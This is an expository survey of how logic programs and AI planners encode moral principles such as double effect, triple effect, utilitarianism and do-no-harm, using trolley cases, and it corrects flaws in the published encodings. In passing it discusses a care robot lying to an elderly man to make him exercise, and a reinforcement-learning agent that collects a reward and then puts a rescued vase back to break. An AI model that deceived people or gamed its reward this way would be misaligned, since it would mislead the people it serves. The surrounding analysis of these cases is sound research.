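An action is impermissible if it leads to a bad event that prevents another bad event. Ian's push makes the trolley crash into the heavy man. This `crash` event kills the man and takes the trolley off the track, which prevents the crash with the two people. In Hank's case, changing the switch alone prevents the crash on the main track, and the man's death prevents nothing. A similar rule covers bad events that cause good ones.

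Two more rules are meant to cover harms that consist in preventing something good, such as blocking a patient's cure so that surgeons can use her organs. As printed, these rules can never apply, because they require an event that the agent has prevented to have consequences or to prevent something else, and in this program only events that occur can do either. The later framework omits them.

That framework applies double effect to the three experimental treatments from the previous section. Of the 50 patients whom Gamma cures, 30 recover only because they receive livers from patients it killed. These deaths lead to cures, so the doctrine forbids Gamma. Alpha is disproportionate because it kills more patients than it cures. This leaves Beta, although Alpha kills fewer people and Gamma has the best total. In the framework's trolley case, the agent can save five people by pushing one man or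 by sending the trolley towards two others. The agent pushes the man under act utilitarianism but diverts the trolley under double effect, so one more person dies.

Lindner and colleagues look for means with an intervention. With two people on the main track, where the paper has five, their equations for Hank are:

```
man_dies := change
two_die := ¬change
```

To check whether the man's death is a means, we set `man_dies` to false, leave the rest alone and see whether the two people still survive. They do, because `two_die` depends only on `change`. Lindner and colleagues don't model the footbridge, but there are two natural ways to do it:

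| What stops the trolley | Equations | Do the two survive if we set `man_dies` to false? | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man's death | `man_dies := push`, `two_die := ¬man_dies` | No | Forbidden |
| The collision with him | `hit := push`, `man_dies := hit`, `two_die := ¬hit` | Yes | Permitted |

The problem of closeness arises again here, because equations that separate the collision from the death permit the push. The 2015 program forbids the push only because its `crash` event kills the man and stops the trolley in one step. If a programmer split this event into a collision that stops the trolley and an injury that kills the man a moment later, the death would prevent nothing and the program would permit the push.

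A programmer can restore the prohibition by counting the collision itself as a harm, for example by giving `hit` a negative utility or adding a right not to be injured. This is reasonable, since being hit by a trolley is bad for anyone, but the verdict then depends on how complete the list of harms is.

The overloaded boat raises the same difficulty. Lindner and colleagues find that double effect permits the crew to throw the biggest man into the sea. They explain that he would have died anyway, so the throw is not a but-for cause of his death. However, their conditions would permit the throw even if he would have survived the sinking in a lifeboat. In their equations, the throw keeps the boat afloat and the man's death does nothing to save the other three, so his death is not a means, and three lives outweigh one.

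*Logic Programming for Modeling Morality* replaces the labels in Saptawijaya and Pereira's earlier programs with a counterfactual. An action is impermissible if its goal would not have been achieved without the harm. This counterfactual is false for Hank. For Ian, its truth again depends on whether we imagine that the man was never hit or that he was hit and lived.

### Harm as an intention

Berreby and colleagues consider using an event as a means equivalent to intending it, so their rules for means also serve as the test for intention. But people can also intend a harm as an end. Suppose Hank hates the man on the side track and changes the switch to kill him. The death prevents nothing and causes nothing good, so the program does not count it as a means. It therefore permits the change, even though Hank's intention makes it wrong under the doctrine.

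HERA can represent this difference because the programmer lists what the agent intends. For the ordinary Hank, the list is `change` and `¬two_die`. For the spiteful Hank, it also includes `man_dies`, which has a negative utility, so the act fails the test for intention and is impermissible. HERA also requires the agent to intend at least one good consequence. A Hank who leans on the lever by accident would not meet this requirement, even though he saves two people.

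The lists must be consistent and include the action, and the action must influence every intended consequence. The causal model does not otherwise determine what goes into them. A programmer who left `man_dies` off the spiteful Hank's list would meet these formal requirements and still get the wrong verdict.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also treat intention separately from causation. The agent must intend a good effect, and the program must not be able to prove that the agent intends a bad one. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is about as general as their own, but point out that it relies on what the program can prove, which the logic has no way to express. An agent using it therefore can't reason about its own verdicts, for instance to work out what else follows if an action is permissible.

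Having to supply intentions by hand is a bigger problem when the program assesses someone else's conduct than when it assesses its own. A robot that plans its own actions has a record of its goals and could read its intentions from them. To judge Hank, it would need evidence about what he wanted.

### Proportion

The 2015 program compares harms and benefits in pairs. An action is impermissible if some bad event it causes involves more people than some good event it causes or some bad event it prevents. This works as intended when there is one group on each track. But if an action kills a group of three and saves two separate groups of two, the program forbids it because three is more than two, even though the action saves four people in total.

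The later framework uses totals instead, and forbids an action under double effect if the principle of benefits against costs forbids it. In the printed code, the rule refers to this principle as `benefitsCosts`, but its label elsewhere is `benC`, so the rule never applies. Treatment Alpha would then be permitted under double effect, contrary to the published results, which presumably come from a corrected version.

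HERA requires the direct consequences of an action to have a positive total. Hank's total is +1, from −1 for the man's death and +2 for the survival of the two people. Here too the definition needs a generous reading, because it counts only variables as direct consequences and survival is the negation of a variable. Without survival, Hank's total would be −1 and he would have to leave the switch alone, but according to the paper he may change it.

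The programs also differ on ties. With one person on each track, both programs by Berreby and colleagues permit Hank to change the switch because the harm is no greater than the benefit. HERA forbids it because the total is zero, and it requires a positive total.

### The empty side track

Dietz Saldanha and colleagues test for a means by removing the person instead of the death. Hank asks himself whether changing the switch would still save the two people if nobody were on the side track. To answer this, the program gets an extra starting state, in which c2, a clear segment 2, replaces h2:

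```
causes(change, t0 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ c2, 1) ← ⊤
```

From here, the trolley rolls onto the side track and nobody dies. The paper says that no event can follow the starting state, but this must be a slip, because `downhill` applies to it. The rule for permissibility has the trolley in the right place:

```
permissible(change) ← prefer(change, donothing)
                    ∧ causes(change, t2 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ c2, 1)
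                    ∧ ¬ab_permissible(change)
ab_permissible(change) ← ⊥
```

Hank may change the switch because all three conditions for permissibility hold: doing so leads to fewer deaths, it would also have saved the two people if the side track had been empty, and no exception applies.

For Ned, Dietz Saldanha and colleagues report that the counterfactual is false, but they don't print the rules for the loop. We can add an event that takes the trolley round an empty loop to the two people:

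```
action(t2 ∘ c2, 1, loopback, t1 ∘ c2, 1) ← ⊤
```

The imagined run then goes as follows:

| Event | Other fluents | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Start | t0, c0, s, h1, h1, c2 | None |
| `downhill` | t2, c0, s, h1, h1, c2 | None |
| `loopback` | t1, c0, s, h1, h1, c2 | None |
| `kill` | t1, c0, s, h1, c2 | d |
| `kill` | t1, c0, s, c2 | d, d |

The two people die, so Ned should fail the test. But the printed rule only requires a state with the trolley on segment 2 and nobody dead, and the run passes through this state after `downhill`. The program would therefore permit Ned to change the switch. As with the `prefer` clause, the problem is that `causes` covers every state along the way. If we use `final` instead and give the imagined case its own label, Hank passes and Ned fails.

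Removing the person has an advantage over removing the death, because nothing stops the trolley if the heavy man isn't there. If we imagine instead that he survives the collision, the trolley may still stop, and the problem of closeness returns.

The test can also forbid too much. Suppose the man on the side track is standing on a plate that holds the switch in position. Without him, the switch would slip back and the two people would die, so Hank would fail the test. But the man's death doesn't help save them, because his weight would hold the switch just as well if the trolley stopped before reaching him.

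### Direct killing and the three verdicts

For the footbridge, Dietz Saldanha and colleagues use an exception to the preference for fewer deaths:

```
ab_prefer(throwdown) ← ⊥
ab_prefer(throwdown) ← intentionaldirectkill(throwdown)
intentionaldirectkill(throwdown) ← ⊤
```

The last line makes the abnormality true, so the program doesn't prefer throwing the man down, and Ian is not permitted to do it. The paper's argument would require a rule that derives the intention from the direct effect, but the program has no such rule. The programmer enters the intention as a fact, much like the label `i_kill`.

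The same predicate separates triple effect from double effect. The man's death is not a direct effect of changing the switch, so for Ned the program assumes that `intentionaldirectkill(change)` is false, and it prefers the change. According to the authors, a properly revised rule would then make the change permissible, but they don't print one. The simplest revision is to drop the condition about the empty track:

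```
permissible(A) ← prefer(A, donothing) ∧ ¬ab_permissible(A)
```

The paper lists these actions as permissible:

| View | Hank (bystander) | Ned (loop) | Ian (footbridge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect | Change the switch | None | None |
| Triple effect | Change the switch | Change the switch | None |
| Utilitarian | Change the switch | Change the switch | Throw the man down |

The utilitarian verdicts come from the number of deaths alone, without the exception for direct killing.

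### Moving the man onto the track

Under triple effect, Ian's verdict depends entirely on the rule that a direct effect is intended. This rule can already contradict the reported judgments about Victor and Walter, who both use levers. Victor's lever is naturally described as opening a trapdoor. The man's fall and his death under the trolley are then ramifications, so the rule permits Victor to do with a lever what it forbids Ian to do with his hands, although the reported judgments condemn both. Walter's lever brings down the bridge and the man with it. If the programmer includes the man's death in the description of the collapse, the death becomes a direct effect, and the rule forbids an action that most respondents permit.

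Ian's own verdict is no more stable. The paper's starting state for the throw already includes the heavy man's death, but in the story as Berreby and colleagues tell it, the trolley kills him. We can follow the story by letting the throw move him from the bridge to segment 1:

```
causes(throwdown, t0 ∘ c0 ∘ h1 ∘ h2 ∘ h2, 1) ← ⊤
```

The footbridge has no switch, so it needs events of its own. The trolley rolls from segment 0 to segment 1, kills anyone there, and goes on to segment 2 only if segment 1 is clear. The two encodings then give:

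| Stage | Death as a direct effect | Death as a ramification |
|---|---|---|
| After the throw | t0, c0, h2, h2; one dead | t0, c0, h1, h2, h2; nobody dead |
| Trolley rolls on | t1, c0, h2, h2; one dead | t1, c0, h1, h2, h2; nobody dead |
| `kill` | Does not apply | t1, c0, h2, h2; one dead |
| Direct killing? | Yes | No |
| Triple effect | Forbidden | Permitted |

Both encodings end in the same state, and Ian makes the same movement with the same purpose. But in the new version, no death is a direct effect of his throw, so nothing overrides the default that the throw is normal. The program ranks the throw above doing nothing, and the revised rule permits it.

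The empty-track test can keep the verdict under double effect the same however the programmer describes the push. If we imagine the footbridge without the heavy man, Ian has nobody to throw and the two people die, so the push fails the test.

Defenders of triple effect can reply that the program tests the wrong event for intention. Saptawijaya and Pereira discuss a variant of the loop in which the side track is empty but a heavy man is standing on a footbridge above it. After changing the switch, the agent also has to push him down. They argue that triple effect forbids this because the agent pushes the man in order to place him in the trolley's path. Putting him there is an intended means, whether or not his death is a direct effect. In the original loop, the man is already on the side track before Ned acts.

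This reply suggests a better rule. An option is impermissible if it puts a person where something then harms him, and if the rescue would fail without him there. We can apply it to the earlier cases:

| Agent | Does he put the man in harm's way? | Would the rescue fail without the man? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hank | No | No | Permitted |
| Ned | No | Yes | Permitted |
| Ian | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |
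| Victor | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |
| Walter | Yes | No, the bridge stops the trolley | Permitted |

These verdicts match the paper's table for triple effect, and they don't depend on which event kills the man. The rule still leaves the programmer some choice in how to describe an action. Suppose a lever swings a section of track, with a man standing on it, into the trolley's path. One programmer might describe this as moving the man and another as changing the track, and Ned's verdict would apply under one description and Ian's under the other.

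A deeper difficulty is that Kamm's distinction concerns the agent's reasons. One Ned might change the switch because the man will stop the trolley, and another in order to have the trolley hit him. Triple effect should permit only the first, but both cause the same events, so neither the paper's rule nor the better one can distinguish them unless someone adds their reasons to the program.

### Whether doing nothing is judged

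A doctrine that forbids Ian to act seems to imply that he may stand still. Most of the encodings don't derive this:

| Encoding | Does the program judge doing nothing? | Can every option fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak completion program | No, it has no rule for it | Yes |
| Prospective logic programs | Only by the number of deaths | No |
| Event calculus (2015) | No, it is not among the options | Yes |
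| Modular framework | No, it is not among the scenarios | Yes |
| HERA | The paper's answers conflict | Yes |
| Deontic cognitive event calculus | Only if the programmer includes it as an action | Yes |

Dietz Saldanha and colleagues give a permissibility rule only for `change`, so whether Hank may do nothing remains unknown. If we wrote the revised rule for `donothing` as well, Hank would have to change the switch, because doing nothing leads to more deaths. Ian would have no permissible option, because the exception for direct killing would rule out the throw and the extra death would rule out doing nothing.

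In the programs of Pereira and Saptawijaya, watching is always an option and is never labelled `i_kill`, so it always satisfies the constraint against intentional killing. The programs then compare the remaining options by the number of deaths. For Hank, changing the switch results in fewer deaths than watching, so in effect he must do it, although double effect only permits it. With one person on each track, the programs select watching. The comparison always leaves the agent at least one option.

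In the 2015 program of Berreby and colleagues, the agent must choose exactly one of two actions, pushing the man or changing the switch. If we put five people on the side track and one on the main track, changing the switch fails the proportionality condition and pushing the man still uses a death as a means, so the program has no answer set. A sensible person would do neither, but the program doesn't include that option.

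In the modular framework, some principles, such as act utilitarianism, choose the best of the available options and so always permit at least one. Others, such as double effect, judge each option against a fixed standard, so every option may fail. If the doctor could choose only between Alpha and Gamma, double effect would forbid both, and Berreby and colleagues include no scenario in which he gives no treatment. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's conditions also apply to each action separately, so they too can forbid every option.

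HERA includes refraining as an option. The paper's table of verdicts lists double effect as "not applicable" to this option, because refraining has no direct consequences. The two people die because `change` is false, not because `refrain` is true. In the text, however, Lindner and colleagues write that the doctrine permits refraining in the trolley case. Applied strictly, their conditions forbid it, because refraining has no good consequence for the agent to intend and its total utility is zero.

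Another of their examples leaves a robot with nothing permissible to do. The robot has to bake a cake or kill three people, and it doesn't know which of these is good. It considers four possibilities equally likely: both are good, both are bad, or only one of them is good. It then sees people praise a cake and condemn a killing, and updates its probabilities:

| | At first | After the praise | After the condemnation |
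|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 25% | 10% | 16% |
| Baking permissible under double effect | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Killing permissible under double effect | 50% | 50% | 20% |

If both are bad, double effect forbids both, because neither has a good consequence. Staying out of the kitchen would be best, but the robot doesn't have that option. Act utilitarianism still permits baking, because a bad cake is better than three deaths.

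### Lies and honest mistakes

The same tests apply to what an agent says. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a care robot wants the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. It tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails to motivate him, which is a lie. The model is a simple chain:

```
false_belief := lie
motivated := false_belief
exercises := motivated
healthy := exercises
```

The false belief has a utility of −1 and Mr Smith's health has a utility of +5, so the lie meets the requirement that the good outweigh the bad. The robot intends only his health. But if we set `false_belief` to false, he no longer becomes healthy, so the false belief is a means to his health. Double effect therefore forbids the lie, although act utilitarianism permits it. A programmer who thinks lying is wrong in itself can instead give `lie` a utility of −1, and the lie then fails the condition on the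 act itself.

These two ways of forbidding the lie give different results when a lie happens to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War, Pablo Ibbieta's captors offer him his life if he reveals where Ramón Gris is hiding. Pablo believes that Gris is staying with his cousins. To make fools of his captors, he tells them that Gris is in the cemetery. But Gris has moved there, and they find him and kill him.

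In a HERA model of the story, Pablo's captors acquire no false belief about where Gris is, so the test for harmful means does not detect Pablo's attempt to deceive them. The model would detect it if the programmer gave lying a negative utility and counted a statement as a lie when the speaker believes it to be false.

Gris's death raises the opposite problem. He would have lived if Pablo had kept quiet, so his death counts against Pablo's statement in the test of proportion. Yet Pablo couldn't have foreseen it, and the doctrine of double effect concerns harms that an agent foresees. HERA's equations describe what would actually happen and don't separately represent what the speaker expects. Lindner and colleagues plan to add uncertainty about causes and intentions. To handle Pablo's case, the program would need one model of the cemetery as it was and another as he imagined it, and would have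 to judge his honesty by the second.

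## Judging whole plans

So far, Hank has made a single choice, but many agents carry out a sequence of actions, called a *plan*. A program that checks each action separately can miss a harm that the actions cause together.

Suppose a barrier on the side track would stop the trolley before it reached the man. Hank can raise the barrier, change the switch, or do both:

| What Hank does | The man on the side track | The two on the main track |
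|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lives | Die |
| Raises the barrier | Lives | Die |
| Changes the switch | Lives | Live |
| Raises the barrier and changes the switch | Dies | Live |

Neither action kills anyone by itself, but together they kill the man. If a planning program accepts the first plan it finds for saving the two people, that plan could easily include the needless step with the barrier.

Checking actions separately can also forbid too much. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) points out that a utilitarian program would then reject any action that temporarily makes things worse, even if a much larger benefit depended on it. Such a program would forbid a surgeon's first incision, for example. The paper therefore defines permissibility for the plan as a whole.

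### The planning language

Their language is an extension of SAS+, a standard notation for planning problems. A problem consists of variables with a finite list of values, actions, an initial state and a goal. In simplified notation, Hank's problem looks like this:

```
man, two:   alive or dead            switch:   main or side
trolley:    start, main or side      barrier:  down or up

raise:      barrier := up
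change:     switch := side
advance (at times 2 and 3):
            if trolley = start and switch = main:   trolley := main
            if trolley = start and switch = side:   trolley := side
            if trolley = main:                      two := dead
            if trolley = side and barrier = up:     man := dead

goal:       two = alive
```

At the start, everyone is alive, the switch is at main and the barrier is down. Hank can perform the actions `raise` and `change` at times 0 and 1. `advance` is a triggered event with a timetable. At each step the agent acts first, and then every event scheduled for that moment occurs if its conditions hold. Hank can therefore change the switch just before the trolley moves, without the extra stretch of track required in the language of Sarmiento and colleagues.

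The timetable can end too early. If Hank had a brake that delayed the trolley by one step, the trolley would reach the main track at time 3. No further `advance` would follow, so the program would wrongly count the two people as saved. The programmer has to schedule enough later events to prevent this.

The *empty action* has no preconditions and no effects, like the null action in a single choice. If a plan ends before the last scheduled event, the program adds empty actions until all scheduled events have occurred. The *empty plan* therefore shows what happens if Hank never acts: the trolley rolls onto the main track at time 2 and kills the two people at time 3.

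Finally, the programmer gives every action and every fact a utility. The value of a plan's outcome is the sum of the utilities of all facts in its final state. Suppose each living person counts as +1, each dead one as −1, and everything else, including Hank's actions, as 0. The empty plan then has a value of 1 − 2 = −1. Raising the barrier and changing the switch has a value of 2 − 1 = +1, and changing only the switch has a value of +3.

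### Six principles for plans

Lindner and colleagues define six principles:

1. Deontology permits a plan if none of its actions has a negative utility.
2. Utilitarianism permits a plan if no other plan leads to a better final state.
3. The do-no-harm principle permits a plan if every harm in its final state would still be there whichever of the plan's actions we deleted.
4. The Asimovian principle permits a plan if no other plan would avoid any of the harms in its final state. Its name comes from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids robots to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction.
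5. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle permits a plan if no harm in its final state is a means to the goal.
6. Double effect permits a plan that satisfies principles 1 and 5, has at least one good fact and no bad fact in its goal, and leads to a final state with a positive value.

As printed, the definition of utilitarianism compares the final state with every reachable state, including the initial state, in which everyone is still alive. Hank could therefore never do anything permissible in the ordinary bystander case. The paper's discussion of the trolley problem makes clear that the comparison should cover only the states after the trolley has run its course. The `prefer` clause needed the same restriction.

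For Hank and the barrier, the principles give these verdicts:

| Principle | Do nothing | Raise the barrier and change the switch | Change only the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Utilitarianism | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Do no harm | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Do no instrumental harm | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
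| Double effect | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

The only harm in the two-step plan's final state is the man's death. If we delete `raise`, the barrier stops the trolley and he lives, so the do-no-harm principle forbids the plan. Deleting `change` would save him too, although the two people would then die. Under this principle, we check each harm separately, even if avoiding it would cause other harms.

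Double effect permits the same plan. Both actions are neutral, the goal contains only the survival of the two people, the man's death does not help save them, and the final state has a value of +1. Yet Hank could have saved all three people by leaving the barrier alone. Philosophers who require an agent to look for less harmful alternatives would not excuse him, but none of the conditions requires comparing his plan with others.

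The empty plan always satisfies the do-no-harm principle because it contains no actions to delete, even if many people die whom Hank could easily have saved. The Asimovian principle can forbid doing nothing, but in the ordinary bystander case it also forbids changing the switch, which leaves Hank without a permissible option. Doing nothing would have avoided the man's death, and changing the switch would have avoided the other two. Any plan that satisfies the Asimovian principle also satisfies do-no-harm, since deleting actions is one way to produce a different plan.

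### What deletion tests detect

To find out whether an effect was a means to the goal, we sometimes have to delete several actions or effects at once. Lindner and colleagues describe a plan to switch on a lamp and light a candle in order to make an object visible. If we delete the illumination from either action, the other still lights the room. We have to delete it from both to see that the illumination was a means to the goal.

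Deleting every occurrence of an action at once doesn't always work either. Suppose each press of a button toggles a lamp, and the plan presses it twice. Deleting both presses doesn't change the lamp's final state, but deleting just one does. The definitions therefore cover every possible set of deletions.

This corrects one failure of the but-for test. If one person started both of the polluting factories from the earlier example, deleting either start alone would still leave the village without water, but deleting both would save its supply, so the do-no-harm principle forbids the plan. If the factories have different owners, however, each owner's plan contains only one start, and the other is an outside event that the test can't delete. The village would lose its water anyway, so the principle permits both plans.

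Deleting an action can make a later one impossible, for example if Hank has to unlock the lever before he can move it. The program then skips the later action. But the skipping rule, as printed, keeps the entire state unchanged for that step, so the trolley doesn't move either. In Hank's case, the trolley would miss its `advance` at time 2, and the timetable would end before the trolley killed anyone. Replacing the impossible action with an empty one would solve this.

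The test for means has a more serious weakness, because it deletes effects only from the agent's own actions. In the paper's footbridge model, a direct effect of the push is that the man is dead on the track. Deleting that effect lets the trolley reach the other people, so his death counts as a means. The push also fails the condition on the act itself, because the programmer gave it a utility of −1.

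Splitting up the events changes the verdict, as it does in the encodings for single actions. If the push is neutral in itself and only puts a living man on the track, where `advance` kills him, his death is not an effect of anything Ian does. The test then has nothing to delete, so double effect permits the push.

A harm can also be a means even if it would have happened anyway. Suppose a surgeon kills a dying patient for his organs, and a transplant is possible only once he is dead. If he would have died by the end of the plan even without her action, the do-no-harm principle permits the killing. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle forbids it, because the transplant would fail if we deleted his death from the effects of her action. Lindner and colleagues use a more abstract example to prove that a plan can satisfy the first principle and violate the second.

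### Why some checks are hard

The principles differ greatly in how much work it takes to check a plan. The paper gives these results:

| Principle | What shows that a plan is impermissible | Complexity of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | A bad action in the plan | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | A set of deleted actions that removes a harm | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | A set of deleted effects that defeats the goal | co-NP-complete |
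| Double effect | The same, or the failure of an easier condition | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | Any plan with a better final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | Any plan that avoids one of the harms | PSPACE-complete |

To judge a plan by deontology, the program only has to go through it once and look up the utility of each action, so a plan twice as long takes about twice as long to check.

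The do-no-harm principle requires us to consider every version of a plan that can be made by deleting some of its actions. A plan with two actions has four versions, counting the original, and one with 20 actions has 1,048,576. If someone tells us which actions to delete, we can quickly confirm that the harm disappears, but to show that the plan is permissible we have to rule out every set of deletions. Problems belong to the class co-NP if a "no" answer can be checked quickly given the right evidence. The hardest problems in this class are called co-NP-complete, and every known method for solving them takes exponential time in the worst case.

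The proof translates a logical formula into a plan with one action for each variable. Keeping an action makes its variable true, and deleting it leaves the variable false. In this plan, deleting actions removes the harm only if the resulting values make the formula true. A fast do-no-harm check would therefore also quickly determine whether a given formula can be true, a problem known to be hard.

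The utilitarian check is harder still because the better alternative may have nothing in common with the plan being assessed and may be far longer. Lindner and colleagues show that this check is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They take an arbitrary planning problem and add two actions. One is always available and earns one point. The other earns a second point but is available only after the agent has solved the original problem. A plan consisting of only the first action is optimal only if the original problem has no solution, so checking that plan is as hard as finding out whether a solution exists. The Asimovian check is equally hard because the program has to search for a plan that avoids each harm.

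For double effect, everything except the test for means is easy. Even for that test, the worst case may be rare, because only the actions that have the harmful effect matter. If only one action in a plan of 20 has that effect, the program needs a single modified run for that harm.

Utilitarianism is among the hardest principles to check for plans, even though it only requires adding up numbers in Hank's original choice. Adding is still easy for plans, but the program no longer has a short list of options to compare.

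### A tree of acts and omissions

Berreby and colleagues also need alternatives that do more than delete actions. Three of their four tests for a causal link require working out what would have happened under every other combination of acts and omissions. With *n* independent yes-or-no choices, there are 2ⁿ scenarios.

Choices are often not independent. In their example, Paul comes across a car wreck with an injured driver. He gives first aid, takes the driver to safety and calls for help, and the driver recovers fully. The program constructs the alternatives by reversing one choice at a time and then looking for later choices that it can reverse in the new scenario:

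| Scenario | What Paul does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | First aid, safety, call | Full recovery |
| s1 | No first aid | The driver dies |
| s2 | First aid, but doesn't take the driver to safety | No recovery |
| s3 | First aid and safety, but no call and no rehabilitation | Partial recovery |
| s35 | First aid and safety, no call, but muscle rehabilitation later | Full recovery |

The digits are the times of the reversed choices, so the program reaches s35 by reversing the call at time 3 and then the omission of rehabilitation at time 5.

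Paul's four choices produce only five scenarios, rather than the 16 that four independent choices would, because the choices depend on each other. He can take the driver to safety only after giving first aid, and can call for help only after doing both. Rehabilitation becomes an option only if he doesn't call. In a simple chain, where each action requires the one before, *n* choices give *n* + 1 scenarios, so 20 choices give 21 instead of more than a million.

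If we applied the deletion test to Paul's original plan, its three actions would give eight versions. Skipping the actions that have become impossible leaves four different courses of events, corresponding to s0, s1, s2 and s3. The test would never produce s35, because deleting actions can't add rehabilitation. It can show what Paul's actions contributed. To find out what else he could have done, a program needs a tree like this one or the search that the utilitarian and Asimovian principles require.

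### Side effects and the choice of baseline

All these principles require a programmer to mark the bad actions or facts in advance. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) consider a planner with an incomplete goal, such as a robot that breaks a vase because nobody told it not to. They define a *fluent side effect* as a fluent that the plan changes although the goal doesn't require the change, and look for a plan with as few of these as possible.

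They find one by adding bookkeeping actions to the planning problem. Once the agent has reached its goal, it must record whether each remaining fluent has changed value. Recording a change adds one penalty point and recording no change adds none, so the plan with the fewest points has the fewest side effects.

Counting changes is a poor measure of harm, however, because it gives moving a switch the same weight as a man's death. Klassen and colleagues therefore also count *goal side effects*, which occur when another agent could have achieved a goal before the plan but can't afterwards. In one of their test problems, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. The oil blocks a beaver that may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon that may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary planner caused 17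 fluent side effects and blocked all three goals. Minimising fluent side effects reduced them to 13 but still blocked all three goals, whereas minimising goal side effects blocked only one. Minimising goal side effects also increased the planning time from 0.5 to 38 seconds.

These definitions compare the final state with the starting state. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead an agent to resist changes that have nothing to do with it, but note that classical planning usually assumes there are no outside events. Under that assumption, the starting state is also the state that would have come about without the agent. A runaway trolley separates the two:

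| | Compared with the starting state | Compared with the empty plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hank does nothing | Two more dead | No difference |
| Hank changes the switch (no barrier) | One more dead | One more dead, two more alive |

With the starting state as the baseline, the deaths of the two people count against Hank even if he does nothing, much as they do under the Asimovian principle. Doing nothing has no side effects if the baseline is the empty plan, which agrees with the do-no-harm principle. But a program that minimised all differences from the empty plan would also count the two people's survival as a side effect, unless saving them was part of its goal.

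*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that both baselines can produce strange behaviour in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. An agent that has to stay close to the starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because the customer would change that state by eating it. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent. If that outcome is the baseline, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

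They propose comparing each state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its *last* action. The agent is then penalised only once for moving the vase and has no reason to put it back. Since a vase breaks some time after it is put on the belt, the program also has to simulate what happens after both states. It has to do the same in Hank's case, because nobody has died yet when the switch moves.

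In the barrier example, this stepwise baseline would detect the man's death but attribute it to whichever action came second. If Hank raises the barrier first, this affects no one, and changing the switch then kills the man. If he changes the switch first, everyone is safe until he raises the barrier, which kills the man. The deletion test gives the same answer in both orders, since deleting either action would save the man.

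The baseline also matters for harms that already exist. Suppose the man is tied to the rails at the start, and Hank unties him and then ties him up again. Lindner and colleagues contrast their do-no-harm principle with earlier versions by Weld and Etzioni, which permit a harm in the final state if it was there at the start, and so would permit Hank's plan. The deletion test forbids the plan because the man would be free without the last step.

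On the other hand, a test of the final state misses any harm that the agent causes and later repairs. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a special fact that becomes true when the harm happens and stays true. Klassen and McIlraith (2021), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, instead propose adding up the differences from the starting state at every step. Their example is someone who leaves the front door open while buying groceries and closes it on returning. The door ends up as it started, but a burglar could have come in while it was open.

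Klassen and McIlraith also distinguish *necessary* side effects, which occur in every plan that achieves the goal, from *discretionary* ones. In the ordinary bystander case, the man's death is a necessary side effect of saving the two people. In the case with the barrier, his death is discretionary, because Hank could have saved them without the man dying. Double effect for plans lacks this distinction, and adding a condition against discretionary harms would forbid the two-step plan.

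A planner can avoid only those side effects that its language can express. If no fluent represents whether a vase is broken, breaking it changes nothing in the model. Klassen and colleagues suggest that planning researchers may have paid little attention to side effects because people usually design a model for one task and leave out whatever seems irrelevant to it. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals may become an important issue for future symbolic planners. Side effects can also be changes in what people know. For example, a household robot that tidied the kitchen cupboards might leave its owner unable to find a cup, even if it damaged none of them. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) extend a method from reinforcement learning to avoid some side effects of this kind in certain cases.

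## Limits as models of moral reasoning

The programs in the previous sections start from a description written by someone who already knew what was on each track, what Hank intended and which facts mattered. Sarmiento and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have mostly studied thought experiments with few factors, few options and no uncertainty about outcomes, far from what an agent faces in the real world.

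### Known and certain outcomes

Suppose the side track runs into a tunnel, so Hank can't see whether it is empty or has five people on it. Most of the programs couldn't represent his problem, because they describe the actual state of the world, not what the agent knows about it. Using such a program to judge him by the true state would mean blaming him for deaths he couldn't have foreseen and approving of a reckless gamble that happened to turn out well.

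Maurice Pagnucco and co-authors address this with a version of the situation calculus that Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque extended to cover knowledge. It adds a relation K, where K(s′, s) means that an agent in situation s considers situation s′ possible. The agent knows that p if p is true in every situation it considers possible:

Knows(p, s) ≡ ∀s′ (K(s′, s) → p(s′))

When the agent looks at something, it discards every situation in which it would have seen something else. In their example, an autonomous car can't stop before it hits a pedestrian, but it can swerve into a side fork. Two other people are crossing the fork, which the car doesn't know unless it looks. If it starts with two possibilities, the calculation goes like this:

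| | What the car considers possible | Deaths if it swerves | Deaths if it goes straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | Fork empty, or two people in it | None or two | One |
| After looking | Two people in the fork | Two | One |

The car knows that going straight kills fewer people only after it looks. There is no reason to include looking as an action in a program without K, because looking changes nothing on the road.

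K lists possibilities without their probabilities, so the car can't distinguish a fork that is almost certainly empty from one that is almost certainly occupied. False beliefs are another difficulty. An agent with knowledge always has the true situation among those it considers possible, but Pablo, in Sartre's story, was mistakenly sure that Gris was with his cousins. We can represent this by leaving the true situation out of those Pablo considers possible. But if he then saw Gris in the cemetery, he would discard all of them, and by the definition above he would "know" every statement, including contradictory ones. The program would need another rule for correcting mistaken beliefs.

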